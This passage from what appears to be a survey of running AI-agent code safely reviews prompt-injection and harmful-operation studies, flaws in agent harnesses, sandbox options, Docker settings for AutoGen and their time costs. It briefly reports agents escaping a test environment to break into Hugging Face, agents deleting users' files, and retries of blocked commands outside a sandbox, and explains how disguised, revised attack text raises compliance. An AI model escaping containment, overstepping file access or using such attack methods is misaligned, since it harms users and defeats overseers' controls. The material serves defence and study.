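Many of RedCode's operations are faulty code that does little visible harm when it runs, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that agents may be less likely to refuse those, so the 80% is not the rate at which Codex agreed to seriously damage a computer. The increase after disguise is more informative. The researchers also tested twelve combinations of models and research frameworks, and the average share of operations carried out rose from 44% to 74% for code and from 28% to a little over half for descriptions.

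The paper's summary describes 44% and 28% as refusal rates. In the detailed results, these figures match the rates at which the agents carried out operations when asked directly, while refusals average about 34% for code and 52% for descriptions. The mistake doesn't affect the rise in unsafe actions, but it undermines the paper's main comparison between what the agents refused and what they ran.

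A test with GPT-4o shows more clearly why refusals are a poor measure. Disguising the malicious instructions without revising them cut refusals from 38% to 8%, but the share of operations carried out barely changed, from 60.4% to 61.1%, because the agent refused less often but still often failed to complete the operation. Revising the instructions based on what had gone wrong raised the share to 93.7%. An attacker who plants text on a website usually gets no such feedback from the victim's agent, but can practice on another copy of the same product.

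### Flaws in the program around the model

An attacker may be able to exploit flaws in an agent's own code without having to persuade the model. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, with access to the shell, files, browser, stored passwords and messaging apps. They started from 602 security advisories published between January 31 and May 15, 2026, and kept the 446 for which they could recover the faulty code. Of these, 12 were critical and 134 were high severity.

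| Kind of flaw | Advisories | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty permission check | 77 | Someone uses a function or resource without the right to it |
| Path traversal | 31 | A file name leads outside the permitted folder |
| Command injection | 30 | Part of an input runs as a shell command |
| Unsafe web request | 20 | An attacker chooses an address that the program then contacts |
| Incomplete blocklist | 16 | The list of forbidden inputs leaves out a dangerous one |
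| Unsafe links | 15 | A link inside a permitted folder leads to files elsewhere |

These familiar programming mistakes are more serious in an agent because it already has so much access. A filter that blocks a list of dangerous commands, such as the one Microsoft describes for AutoGen, is open to the fifth kind of flaw because it can only block commands someone thought to include.

The audit also found flaws in how OpenClaw assembles the model's input. One version copied the name of the working folder into the system message, so a carefully chosen folder name could insert an instruction. OpenClaw also wrote a Telegram web address into an error message, which could expose information without the model's involvement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even a model that refuses every dangerous request can't make such a program safe.

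Ordinary code scanners miss most of these flaws. Two widely used scanners found 21.7% and 13.8% of the 217 advisories that the researchers had set aside for testing. With rules written for agent software, they found 66.8% and 75.1%. This measure is generous because a warning anywhere in a file that the developers later corrected counted as a find. On the current OpenClaw code, each scanner produced more than 3,400 warnings, and only 6 of the 50 that the researchers checked matched a real instance of the flaw.

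The audit covers one program and only flaws that someone had already reported, so it doesn't show whether OpenClaw is worse than its rivals. Larger companies make similar mistakes. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that researchers disclosed in September 2026. Marketplaces tie each plugin to one reviewed version of its code. The four agents requested that version but never checked that the code they received matched it, so an attacker could run different code without the user clicking anything.

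### How well newer models resist

Newer models resist prompt injection better, but resistance varies between models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it was lower in coding tasks (2.5%) than in tasks with other tools (4.8%).

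These rates count only attacks that also met conditions on the model's final answer, usually that it hid what had happened. A better measure of potential damage is how often the model took the harmful action at all, which was about 16% of attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1% to 3% for the more resistant models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. However, the participants could see the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker would often lack.

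Later models do better still. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack succeeded. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark. These results can't be compared with the competition's percentages because the tests count attempts differently.

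A model's resistance also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the cumulative success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative rate would have reached 86% after ten. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to break than others, so the average is a poor guide to the risk in a particular user's scenario.

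An agent's total risk grows with each hostile page it reads, just as its risk of an accidental loss grows with each command it runs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent reads 1,000 pages a day and that each hostile page has a 0.5% chance of success. If one page in 1,000 is hostile, the agent reads 365 hostile pages in a year, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 84%. If only one in 100,000 is hostile, it reads about four, and the chance is about 2%. Nobody has a good estimate of the real share, and it may grow as attackers find that agents are worth targeting.

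This calculation also assumes that each hostile page succeeds or fails independently, but attackers can reuse what works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The attacks that had worked against Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. An attacker who finds one reliable text can put it on thousands of pages, where it may affect many users of the same model at once.

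Gray Swan has continued the competition with further rounds through August 2026. It has also organized a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agents in commercial use, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Those attacks have to get past the harness as well as the model.

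## Choosing what separates the code from your computer

No current model resists every hostile instruction, and even a script written for a harmless task can delete a home folder by mistake. Limits on what the code can reach reduce the damage in both cases, because they apply no matter what the model writes. The options range from operating-system rules for a single program to running the code on a separate computer in a data center.

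### Six options, from weakest to strongest

In the table, "host" means the computer that runs the sandbox. Mounting a host folder makes it appear inside the sandbox.

| Option | What separates the code from the host | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local execution | Only the user's own permissions | Actions that need administrator rights | The user's files, saved passwords and network |
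| Process-level rules, such as Sandlock | Rules that the kernel applies to one program | Files and network addresses that the rules don't allow | Everything the rules allow, and flaws in the kernel |
| Docker container | A separate view of files, processes and network | Host files that nobody has mounted | Mounted files, the network unless someone switches it off, and flaws in the kernel |
| Container with gVisor | A substitute kernel in front of the real one | Most direct contact with the host's kernel | Mounted files, the network, and flaws in gVisor |
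| MicroVM | A separate kernel on virtual hardware | Direct contact with the host's kernel | Shared files, the network, and flaws in the software that runs the microVM |
| Hosted sandbox | Another company's computer | Access to the user's computer | Uploaded data, the network, and any passwords supplied to it |

The order is approximate. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) treats containers as weaker than microVMs but leaves open where macOS's built-in sandbox belongs, because that depends on which attacks it has to stop. Configuration also matters, since strict rules for one program protect a user's files better than a container with the whole home folder mounted.

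The large deletions of 2026 happened during local execution, which AG2 recommends only for development and testing. AG2's *execute code*, the reference page for an older function, states that the function doesn't enforce its time limit when code runs locally on Windows.

Process-level rules leave the program on the same system but restrict what it can do. A program can only open a file or a network connection through a system call to the kernel, which can reject the call. Sandlock, a Linux tool by Wang and Zheng, uses two existing kernel features. Landlock limits which files and network ports a program can use, and seccomp blocks whole types of system call. The limits also apply to any programs that the restricted program starts.

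Some decisions depend on details that appear only during the run, such as the address a script tries to contact. In these cases, the kernel pauses the program while Sandlock's supervisor checks the request. If the supervisor approves a connection, it opens the connection itself using its own copy of the address, so the script can't swap in a different one after the check. The rules can also become stricter during the run, for instance by cutting off the network once the packages are installed.

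Sandlock's rules worked in all ten cases Wang and Zheng tried, including attempts to read a forbidden file and contact an unlisted host. The tool's own developers designed these tests to check normal operation, so they don't show how well Sandlock would withstand a determined attacker. Sandlock won't start on a Linux kernel older than 6.12. Its memory limit is enough for a faulty program, but Wang and Zheng consider the kernel's own resource limits stronger against a hostile one.

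If the command that wiped a Mac user's home folder in December 2025 had run inside a Docker container, it would have wiped only the container's home folder, as long as the real one wasn't mounted. But a container's system calls still go to the shared kernel.

gVisor, from Google, adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It answers most of the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel, so an attacker has to break through gVisor first. Docker can run containers with gVisor and keep the same images and mounted folders. The drawbacks, according to Wang and Zheng, are slower system calls and problems with some build tools.

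The processor helps isolate a microVM and its kernel from the host. To escape, a program has to get past the virtual machine monitor, the software that supplies the virtual hardware. Prasakis notes that Amazon runs customers' code this way in its Lambda and Fargate services.

Docker's *Sandboxes* describes a product that puts a coding agent in a microVM, either on the user's computer or in Docker's cloud. Each microVM has its own copy of the Docker software, so an agent can build and start containers without touching the user's copy. Files that the agent writes still reach the user's computer, because the product synchronizes the agent's workspace, as Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* points out. Docker's claim that there is "no path back to the host" is therefore too strong.

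A hosted sandbox usually uses one of these mechanisms on someone else's computer. E2B uses microVMs, while Prasakis lists Daytona as offering both microVMs and isolation with a shared kernel, so a buyer has to ask which a plan includes. The main benefit is that the user's photos and saved passwords aren't on the machine, though the provider receives whatever the user uploads. OpenAI lets developers set a network policy, an expiry time and a memory limit of 1 to 64 gigabytes for its hosted containers. Docker charges from $0.07 an hour for one processor core and 2 gigabytes of memory to $1.12 for 16 cores and 32 gigabytes.

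### How AutoGen runs code in Docker

Early versions of AutoGen ran the model's code locally unless the developer chose otherwise. In January 2024, Microsoft's *Code execution in docker* announced that version 0.2.8 would use Docker by default, because new users could easily overlook the risk of local execution. If Docker isn't running, version 0.2.8 stops with an error, and the developer has to start Docker or explicitly choose local execution.

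Microsoft lets users opt out easily, through a setting for a single agent or an environment variable for all of them. The change therefore prevents people from running code locally without knowing it, but they can still choose to do so if they find Docker inconvenient.

A later part of AutoGen is less strict. Praxen's *AutoGen Code Execution Subsystem Analysis Report* (2026), an automated audit, found that the function for picking a default executor switches to local execution when Docker is unavailable and only prints a warning. If the agent is unattended, nobody may see the warning. A developer can prevent the switch by naming the Docker executor directly.

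Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors.docker._docker_code_executor* shows how that executor works in version 0.4 and later:

1. **It finds the image.** The default is python:3-slim, a small image with Python. If the image isn't on the computer, the executor downloads it.
2. **It mounts the working folder.** The folder appears inside the container as /workspace, and programs there can read and change it. If the developer hasn't named a folder, the executor creates a temporary one.
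3. **It starts the container.** A shell inside the container then waits for commands.
4. **It runs the code.** As in local execution, the executor saves each code block in the working folder and runs it as a new process, with a default limit of 60 seconds. Here the process runs inside the container.
5. **It returns the output.** The result contains the exit code and the text from all the blocks that ran. After a timeout, the Docker executor keeps any output it has already received, whereas the local one discards it.
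6. **It stops the container.** By default, Docker then removes it.

In the stock-chart task, the script would save the chart in /workspace, and the user could open the same file from the working folder on the host. If the working folder is temporary, however, the executor deletes it and the chart when the container stops.

The image needs only Python and a basic shell, so a developer can build one that already contains yfinance, pandas and matplotlib.

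Documentation differs on how long a container lasts. According to the AG2 Classic guide, the executor starts a container for each code file. But the guide's own example stops the executor only when the developer no longer needs it, and AG2 describes a setting that removes the container once it stops. According to Microsoft, the original version of the same executor runs all commands in one container. The guide's statement that each file gets its own container therefore seems to describe an older method.

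| Version | How long the container lasts |
|---|---|
| AutoGen 0.2.8 with the use_docker setting, and AG2's older execute_code function | One execution |
| DockerCommandLineCodeExecutor in AutoGen 0.2 and AG2 Classic | Until the executor stops |
| The same executor in AutoGen 0.4 and later | Until the executor stops |
| AG2's newer run_code tool with Docker | From the first call onward, shared by later calls |

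A persistent container lets one script use a library that an earlier script installed. It also lets a malicious package from one task interfere with the next, so a task with untrusted input should get its own container.

### A safe configuration, setting by setting

Docker's protection depends heavily on its settings. The executor in AutoGen 0.4 and later doesn't set an unprivileged user, restrict the network or limit memory, and has no options for doing so. Praxen found the same gaps. Its claim that the code has full administrator powers in the container is exaggerated, because Docker withholds many of those powers by default.

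AG2 Classic is easier to secure because it passes extra settings on to Docker. The configuration below is for a version of the stock-chart task in which the user has already saved the prices to a file:

```python
executor = DockerCommandLineCodeExecutor(
    image="stock-charts:1",      # libraries already installed
    work_dir="chart-job",        # a new folder with the price file
    timeout=60,
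    container_create_kwargs={
        "network_mode": "none",
        "user": "1000:1000",
        "cap_drop": ["ALL"],
        "security_opt": ["no-new-privileges"],
        "mem_limit": "512m",
        "pids_limit": 100,
    },
)
```

The **mounted folder**, chart-job, should contain only copies of the files the task needs. It has to be writable because the executor saves scripts there. If the developer doesn't specify a folder, AG2 mounts the current one, which may hold a whole project. Microsoft's newer executor uses a temporary folder by default and can mount further folders as read-only, which suits large data sets. However, the example in its source code mounts a user's entire home folder as writable, and copying that line would remove most of the benefit of using Docker.

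A container doesn't receive the environment variables of the program that starts it, so the key for the language model stays outside unless someone passes it in. AG2's example of extra settings passes in a token (a kind of password for programs). A script can print any token it can read, and its output then goes to the model.

If a task requires an account, a program outside the sandbox, called a proxy, can add the credential to the agent's requests. Anthropic does this for GitHub, according to its *Beyond permission prompts*. The proxy first checks each request, for instance to confirm that the agent is sending code only to the agreed branch, then attaches the credential and forwards the request. The agent can still misuse whatever the proxy allows, but it can't copy the credential and use it elsewhere.

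Setting the container's network to "none" disconnects it from the network. The price download and pip would then fail, so the libraries have to be in the image and the prices in the folder. A task that needs the internet should be able to reach only named hosts, which requires a firewall or proxy in addition to Docker. Anthropic publishes an example container whose firewall blocks every address that isn't on an allowlist.

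A list of permitted hosts can still let data leak because, as Wang and Zheng point out, an attacker may receive it through a service the agent legitimately uses. Sandlock can narrow the permission to certain kinds of request or parts of a site. For encrypted connections, which most sites use, this works only if the program accepts a certificate that lets Sandlock read the traffic.

By default, code in the python:3-slim image runs as root, the administrator account. In an ordinary Docker setup, this is the same account as root on the host, so a program that escapes the container has far more power than it would as a normal user. The setting "1000:1000" selects an ordinary user and group by number. On Linux, that user needs permission to write to chart-job. The next two settings remove the remaining administrator powers and stop programs from gaining new ones.

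The example limits memory to 512 megabytes, the same as AG2's newer Docker setting, and allows 100 processes at once, so a faulty script can't fill the computer's memory or start thousands of copies of itself. It can still fill the disk through the mounted folder. The 60-second limit applies to each script, but a program started in the background can keep running after the script ends normally, until the container stops. AG2's older function has a default limit of 600 seconds, which is long for code that draws a chart.

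Programs control Docker through a special file called a socket. Any program that can use the socket can have Docker start a container with any of the host's folders mounted, which amounts to administrator access to the host. Model-written code should therefore never run in a container that contains the socket.

Microsoft does recommend mounting the socket in one case, when the AutoGen application itself runs in a container and needs the socket to start a second container for the model's code. This is reasonable as long as the code runs only in the second container. But by default, if AutoGen 0.2.8 is already inside a container, it runs the code there instead of starting a second one. A developer who combined that default with a mounted socket would give the model's code control of Docker.

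To check the configuration for mistakes, the developer can have the executor run a short script that tries to read a harmless file elsewhere on the host, tries to contact a website, and prints its user ID. The first two attempts should fail, and the user ID should be 1000.

### What Docker does not protect

A container works on the mounted files themselves, not on copies. If a script deletes everything in /workspace, the files disappear from the host as well. A user who mounts a project for an agent to edit should have a backup, because Docker allows harmful edits as well as useful ones.

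Files written inside a sandbox have also caused harm when trusted programs outside the sandbox used them. Anthropic advises users to review all writable folders after an unattended run.

Docker's default network setting gives a container access to the internet, so a script could send a mounted customer list to a stranger or delete records in an online database without leaving the container. Prasakis distinguishes the boundary between the sandbox and the host from the boundary between the sandbox and everyone else. A microVM makes only the first much stronger, so with an open network it can leak a file as easily as a container can.

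The third gap is the kernel, which containers share with the host. A flaw in it may let a program escape to the host or into other containers. Docker's security documentation, quoted in *Microsoft's AutoGen* by E2B, which sells a competing kind of sandbox, warns that a container's default powers and mounts "may provide incomplete isolation", especially in combination with kernel flaws. On a Mac, containers run inside a Linux virtual machine, so a program that exploited the kernel would first reach that machine rather than macOS. It could still reach any of the user's folders that the virtual machine shares.

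Very capable agents make all of these boundaries less reliable. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

As Anthropic's guide also notes, when an agent reads a private file to answer a question, the text goes to the company that runs the model, even if the agent is in a sandbox. The user can avoid this only by running the model on their own hardware or by not giving the agent the file.

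### What leading coding agents do by default

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code start from different defaults. The table uses OpenAI's documentation from June 2026 and Anthropic's from October 2026.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for local commands | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Usually only the current workspace | The working folder, a temporary folder, and any folders the user adds |
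| Network in the sandbox | Off | Claude Code asks for approval when a command first needs a new site |

Like Sandlock, both sandboxes work through the operating system and share its kernel. OpenAI pairs the Codex sandbox with an approval policy that determines when the agent must ask before acting. Users can remove both protections by choosing full access and no approvals, and most of the deletions by GPT-5.6 happened in sessions with full access. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows that the company's own configuration allows only the read-only and workspace modes. Workspace mode doesn't necessarily hide secrets, but OpenAI describes a setting that makes chosen files unreadable.

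With the sandbox off, Claude Code depends on its permission rules and prompts. Turning it on leaves several gaps, which Anthropic documents:

- It covers shell commands only. Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and some helper programs run with the user's full access.
- It doesn't work directly on Windows, where commands run without it. A Windows user has to run Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux within Windows. The developer who lost 48,000 files in September was on Windows.
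- If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, commands run without it.
- If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may try the command again outside it. Claude Code normally asks the user first, but if the user has switched off permission prompts, the second attempt runs without a question.

Setting failIfUnavailable to true makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and setting allowUnsandboxedCommands to false stops it from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox. Someone who turns off permission prompts because the sandbox is on should change both settings.

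Defaults matter because many people never add a sandbox themselves. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 68 of 80 respondents used coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those users ran them in a sandbox. Most invitations went to Prasakis's professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and students at Georgia Tech, so the percentage may be quite different among developers in general.

### Matching the option to the situation

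Process-level rules are usually enough when someone is watching an agent work on their own trusted files. They block most accidents outside the project and let the agent use the tools already on the computer. Anthropic recommends Claude Code's built-in sandbox for this. For unattended runs without permission prompts, it tells users to put the entire agent in a container, a virtual machine or a stricter version of the sandbox, so that the file tools and helper programs are isolated too. A container is also a good choice when an agent will install many packages. The project still needs a backup in either case.

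An agent that handles untrusted input needs a stricter setup, even when only one person uses the computer. If the agent has to summarize spreadsheets uploaded by strangers, for example, each spreadsheet can go into a new container with no network, passwords or other files. A hostile instruction in the spreadsheet could then spoil the summary or waste computing time, but it couldn't steal private data. If the agent also has to run a stranger's program, a microVM is the better choice, because the program may attack the kernel.

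A server that runs code for many users has to protect both itself and the users from one another. Wang and Zheng recommend microVMs for hostile code from several customers, even though their own tool is lighter. Each user should get a separate microVM with separate files and credentials, since two users in one microVM would still share a kernel. Where the server's hardware or cloud plan doesn't support virtual machines, containers with gVisor are the next best choice. A small team may prefer a hosted service to running its own servers, but the team still has to decide which hosts the code can contact and which data to upload.

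## How much time isolation adds

Every sandbox adds some delay, and a developer who finds Docker slow may be tempted to run code locally again. The delay depends mainly on how often a sandbox starts and what the computer has to download first. An agent that keeps one container open loses well under a second on a job of several minutes. If each script gets a new container without the libraries the script needs, preparing the container can take longer than running the script.

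### The parts of a run

Isolation changes some parts of a run and leaves others alone.

| Part | What takes the time | Effect of isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | The model reads the conversation and writes a reply | None |
| Sandbox start | Docker or another tool prepares a separate environment | Isolation adds this part |
| Image download | The computer fetches and unpacks the container's files | Containers add this part, but only until the image is on the computer |
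| Package installation | pip downloads and installs missing libraries | Often longer, because a new container lacks libraries that the user already has |
| Import | Python loads the libraries into memory | Usually small, since every new Python process has to do this |
| The program itself | The script calculates, reads files and uses the network | Small for calculations, larger for many tiny file or network operations |

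The model call is often the longest part of an agent's run. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code in Docker with two open models, Gemma and Qwen, on five benchmarks. Model calls took 71% to 98% of the time and tools took the rest. The tool share was largest on a benchmark that involves a lot of web searching, which is slow with or without a sandbox.

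In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), parts other than the model dominated the running time in half of ten applications, and in one of them a desktop running in a container took over 70% of the time. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, measured 144 runs of coding tasks. The model took 40% to 45% of the total time, and starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48%. The runs averaged about 6 or 11 minutes, depending on the model, so startup took minutes.

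Most of that startup time came from an unusual setup in which the researchers ran images of 2.9 to 17.3 gigabytes without administrator rights in Podman, an alternative to Docker. Podman had to remap the ownership of the files in each image before the agent could begin. A small Python image has far fewer files to remap.

### Starting the sandbox

Wang and Zheng list startup times of about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 100 for Firecracker (a program that runs microVMs), 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. They developed Sandlock, so they have an interest in the comparison. Their paper doesn't describe any test that produced the gVisor and Firecracker figures.

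Researchers timed Sandlock and ordinary Docker on a computer with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor and 8 gigabytes of memory. Each ran a command that prints one line of text, and the researchers took the median of 20 runs. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the time the command takes without a sandbox. Docker took about a quarter of a second, roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock.

Docker can take much longer to start on other machines. In *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, Khan (2026) started each of three images 50 times on three systems that already stored the images. A Python image took 0.55 seconds to start on a cloud machine with a solid-state drive, 1.33 seconds on the same type of machine with a hard disk, and 1.86 seconds on a Mac. Image size made almost no difference on the solid-state drive. On the Mac, startup times varied by about half a second between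 runs. Docker needs a virtual machine on the Mac, but that may not explain the whole gap because the Mac also had a different processor.

The isolation itself takes little of this time. On the cloud machines, Linux needed only about 8 milliseconds to create a container's separate views of the system. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) measured about 65 milliseconds for runc, the program Docker normally uses to launch containers, on its own. That test used different hardware, but it suggests that most of the delay comes from Docker's other preparations. gVisor's *Performance Guide* also attributes most of the startup overhead in its tests to Docker.

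Local execution also takes time to start. According to *EffGen* (2026), starting a lightly isolated Python process and printing a greeting took a median of 28 milliseconds.

Suppose an agent runs 20 scripts, and the model takes 3 seconds to write each one. The model calls take 60 seconds. If each script gets a new container and each start takes 0.3 seconds, the containers add 20 × 0.3 = 6 seconds, or 10%. If the agent keeps one container for all 20 scripts, it pays the 0.3 seconds once, or 0.5%. The other startup times give these totals:

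| Sandbox | One start | Added to 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| New Sandlock process each time | 0.006 s | 0.12 s |
| New Firecracker microVM each time | 0.1 s | 2 s |
| New gVisor sandbox each time | 0.2 s | 4 s |
| New Docker container each time, Wang and Zheng's figure | 0.3 s | 6 s |
| New Docker container each time, Khan's cloud machine with a solid-state drive | 0.55 s | 11 s |
| New Docker container each time, Khan's Mac | 1.86 s | 37 s |
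| One Docker container for all runs | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |

AutoGen's current Docker executor and AG2's run_code tool both reuse their container, so the last row applies to them. Even on the Mac, starting the container once would add only about 2 seconds.

A sandbox can also start while the model is still writing. Zhang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBox*, timed 32 sandboxes for agent tools. Most took 2 to 4 seconds to become ready, and the heaviest took about 20. Their software monitors the model's reply as it arrives and starts the sandbox it seems likely to need. Compared with waiting for the full request, this and some related changes made the slowest 1% of responses up to 2.9 times faster. A wrong guess wastes memory and processor time. A developer whose agent always uses the same container can avoid guessing by starting it before the first model call.

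### Downloads, installations and imports

Downloading a missing image takes much longer than starting a container. Sivaraman and colleagues built an image containing pandas, PyTorch (a machine learning library) and NLTK (a text-processing library). They started a container from it on a machine that had a 1 gigabit per second connection and no copy of the image. The container was ready after 17.4 seconds. Downloading and unpacking the layer containing the three libraries took 15.0 seconds, while starting the container and importing the libraries took 2.1 seconds.

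The computer keeps the image, so it doesn't have to be downloaded again for the next container. Running code locally also avoids a download, but only if the user has already installed the libraries.

An agent that uses a new container each time spends time reinstalling libraries. Sivaraman and colleagues ran 1,535 data science scripts in separate gVisor sandboxes. Installing and importing the libraries took 7.31 hours in all, or about 17 seconds per script, while the scripts ran for about 6 seconds on average. Using one large image with the common packages already installed cut preparation to 2.07 hours, or just under 5 seconds per script.

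Most of the remaining time went on imports. When Python first loads a library, it translates the source code into bytecode, which it can save for later. The researchers imported pandas, PyTorch and NLTK individually from the large image. Each import took 2.74 to 7.28 seconds without saved bytecode and 1.00 to 2.80 seconds with it, so an image should include the bytecode.

Local execution also has this delay. With a command-line executor, a script that uses pandas has to import it again in every repair round. If each import takes one second, imports take 20 seconds across 20 scripts, over three times as long as the 20 container starts in the example. Later imports are usually faster because the operating system keeps recently read files in memory. A Jupyter session avoids the repetition by keeping the libraries loaded.

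A memory snapshot can give a new sandbox the same advantage. It is a saved copy of a running sandbox's memory, made after Python has imported the libraries. Restoring one took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds in the same test. From 50 snapshots of different sizes, the researchers derived a formula for the restore time in seconds:

T = 0.32 + 0.0031 × S

S is the size of the snapshot in megabytes. The first term is the fixed time to create the sandbox, and the second is the time to restore its memory. A 100-megabyte snapshot therefore takes 0.32 + 0.31 = 0.63 seconds.

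If the snapshot lacks a library that the script needs, importing that library adds to the run time. Putting every library into one snapshot would avoid this but slow down every restore. Suppose a library occupies 300 megabytes and takes 3 seconds to import. Including it adds 0.93 seconds to every run and saves 3 seconds in each run that uses it, so it reduces total run time if more than 31% of runs use the library.

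Readie, the researchers' own system, makes this choice for many libraries at once. It used 33 snapshots for the 1,535 scripts and cut total preparation time to 0.33 hours, or 0.77 seconds per script. The average was 1.86 seconds on a separate set of scripts, which another agent had written without knowledge of the ones used for planning.

The gain for a whole agent is smaller. The researchers recorded the code that an agent wrote for 1,084 data analysis tasks, then replayed it in the benchmarks' own sandboxes and in Readie. The replay took 4.40 hours in the sandboxes and 3.35 hours in Readie, a difference of about 3.5 seconds per task. These times exclude the model calls, so a user's total wait would fall by a smaller percentage.

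### Delays while the program runs

A container hardly slows a calculation, because the program's instructions run directly on the processor. Programs that send many small messages can slow down more. Wang and Zheng tested Redis, a database that often handles thousands of small requests per second, with 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients. Redis ran at about 76% of its unsandboxed speed in Docker and showed no measurable slowdown in Sandlock.

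A script that downloads a few share prices would lose less than 24% of its speed, since it spends most of its time waiting for the website. The ranking also depends on the test. A small network exchange takes 55 microseconds when Sandlock checks every message and 20 when it doesn't, compared with 19 in Docker. Neither difference matters next to a model call, which takes several seconds.

gVisor affects programs in a similar pattern. According to its guide, it adds nothing to pure calculation but slows system calls, network traffic and work with many small files. Most of the guide's tests used an old way of intercepting system calls that has by far the highest cost, so a current installation should do better. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, reports figures from a healthcare technology company that runs nine agents. gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection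 and 20% to 40% to reading files in sequence. The company's model calls took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Maiti doesn't explain how the company measured the delays.

Where a script saves its files may also matter. On the cloud machine with a solid-state drive, Khan wrote a 256-megabyte file at a median of 1.1 megabytes per second in the container's own storage and 194 in a mounted volume. The first figure is surprisingly low for a new file, and speeds varied widely between runs, so the test may be partly responsible. On the Mac there was no clear difference. Saving large results in a mounted folder, as AutoGen's Docker executor does by default, is still a sensible precaution. On a Mac, though, files shared with a container must pass between macOS and the virtual machine, and Mainardi (2023) noted that every available method of sharing them had problems.

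Containers seem to add most of their delay before an agent starts work. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared training coding agents in Docker containers with training them in lighter sandboxes that didn't need container images. Preparing an environment took about 90 seconds with containers and 23 seconds with the sandboxes. Once the agents were working, each step took between 0.21 and 0.25 seconds in either setup. The researchers ran 128 environments at once, so one developer with one container should wait much less than 90 seconds.

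### Fewer model calls

Developers can often speed up an agent more by reducing the number of model calls than by removing isolation. CodeAct does this by combining many tool requests in one program. In the order-totals test in Microsoft's *CodeAct in Agent Framework* (2026), it cut the time from 27.81 to 13.23 seconds and the token count from 6,890 to 2,489. Both versions used the same model, prompt and five tools. The 14.58 seconds saved is enough time for 48 Docker starts at 0.3 seconds each.

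Microsoft ran this test on its own product and describes the result as "one data point". It gave the same figures when it promoted CodeAct again in June 2026. Agents that need only one or two tools gain little from CodeAct, and it is a poor choice when a person has to approve each action separately.

AutoGen's original pair of agents already has much of this advantage, because the assistant agent writes whole scripts. The stock-chart task needed only two replies from the model.

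Failed attempts can add far more time than a sandbox does. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, Gemma averaged 18 turns per task on a data analysis benchmark when it could reason before replying. With reasoning switched off, it averaged 109, mainly because 95% of its attempts to edit files failed and it kept trying. At 3 seconds per reply, the 91 extra turns would take over four and a half minutes. Replies with reasoning take longer to write, which would offset part of the difference.

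### When local execution is noticeably faster

Running code locally has its clearest advantage when a computer runs many short scripts with no model call in between. Starting a new container for each of 1,000 scripts takes 5 minutes at 0.3 seconds per start, or 31 minutes at the 1.86 seconds Khan measured on a Mac. If the scripts can safely share a container, doing so avoids nearly all of this delay.

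Isolation also adds noticeable time when the container has to install libraries that are already on the user's computer. An image that includes the libraries avoids the installation after the first download. If a single quick script needs an image of several gigabytes, the download may take longer than everything else, and running the script locally will be faster.

Most people won't notice the added time if the image is already on the computer and one container stays open for the whole task. Model calls take seconds, and a ten-minute calculation takes about as long inside the container as outside it.

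If even Docker takes too long to start on a Linux computer, using process-level rules is better than removing the isolation. Sandlock takes about 5 milliseconds per start, so it would add only about 5 seconds in total to the 1,000 small scripts.

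## Making a run repeatable on another computer

A container image with the libraries already installed saves time and makes a run easier to repeat elsewhere. A colleague may want to check a result, or the user may need the same chart next year. A container helps with some parts of repeating a run more than others.

| Question | What can go wrong | How much a container helps |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same code run on another computer? | A library or file is missing | A lot, if the image contains everything the code needs |
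| Does it give the same result? | Library versions, input data, random numbers or processors differ | Partly, because it fixes the libraries but not live data or hardware |
| Would the agent write the same code again? | The model chooses another method or other libraries | Hardly at all, because the difference arises in the model |

A script can run on any computer and still give a different result each time. One example in AG2's documentation plots 100 random points and saves the picture. Every run ends with exit code 0, meaning success, but produces a different picture. To draw the same points again, the script would need a fixed seed, the number from which the random generator starts.

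### What local execution hides

The stock-chart transcript shows yfinance 0.2.36, pandas 2.1.4 and matplotlib 3.9.2 already installed on a developer's Mac. The model's installation command named no versions, so the same command would install the newest ones in an empty container. An ellipsis replaces the rest of pip's output, so the transcript doesn't show the versions of the indirect dependencies.

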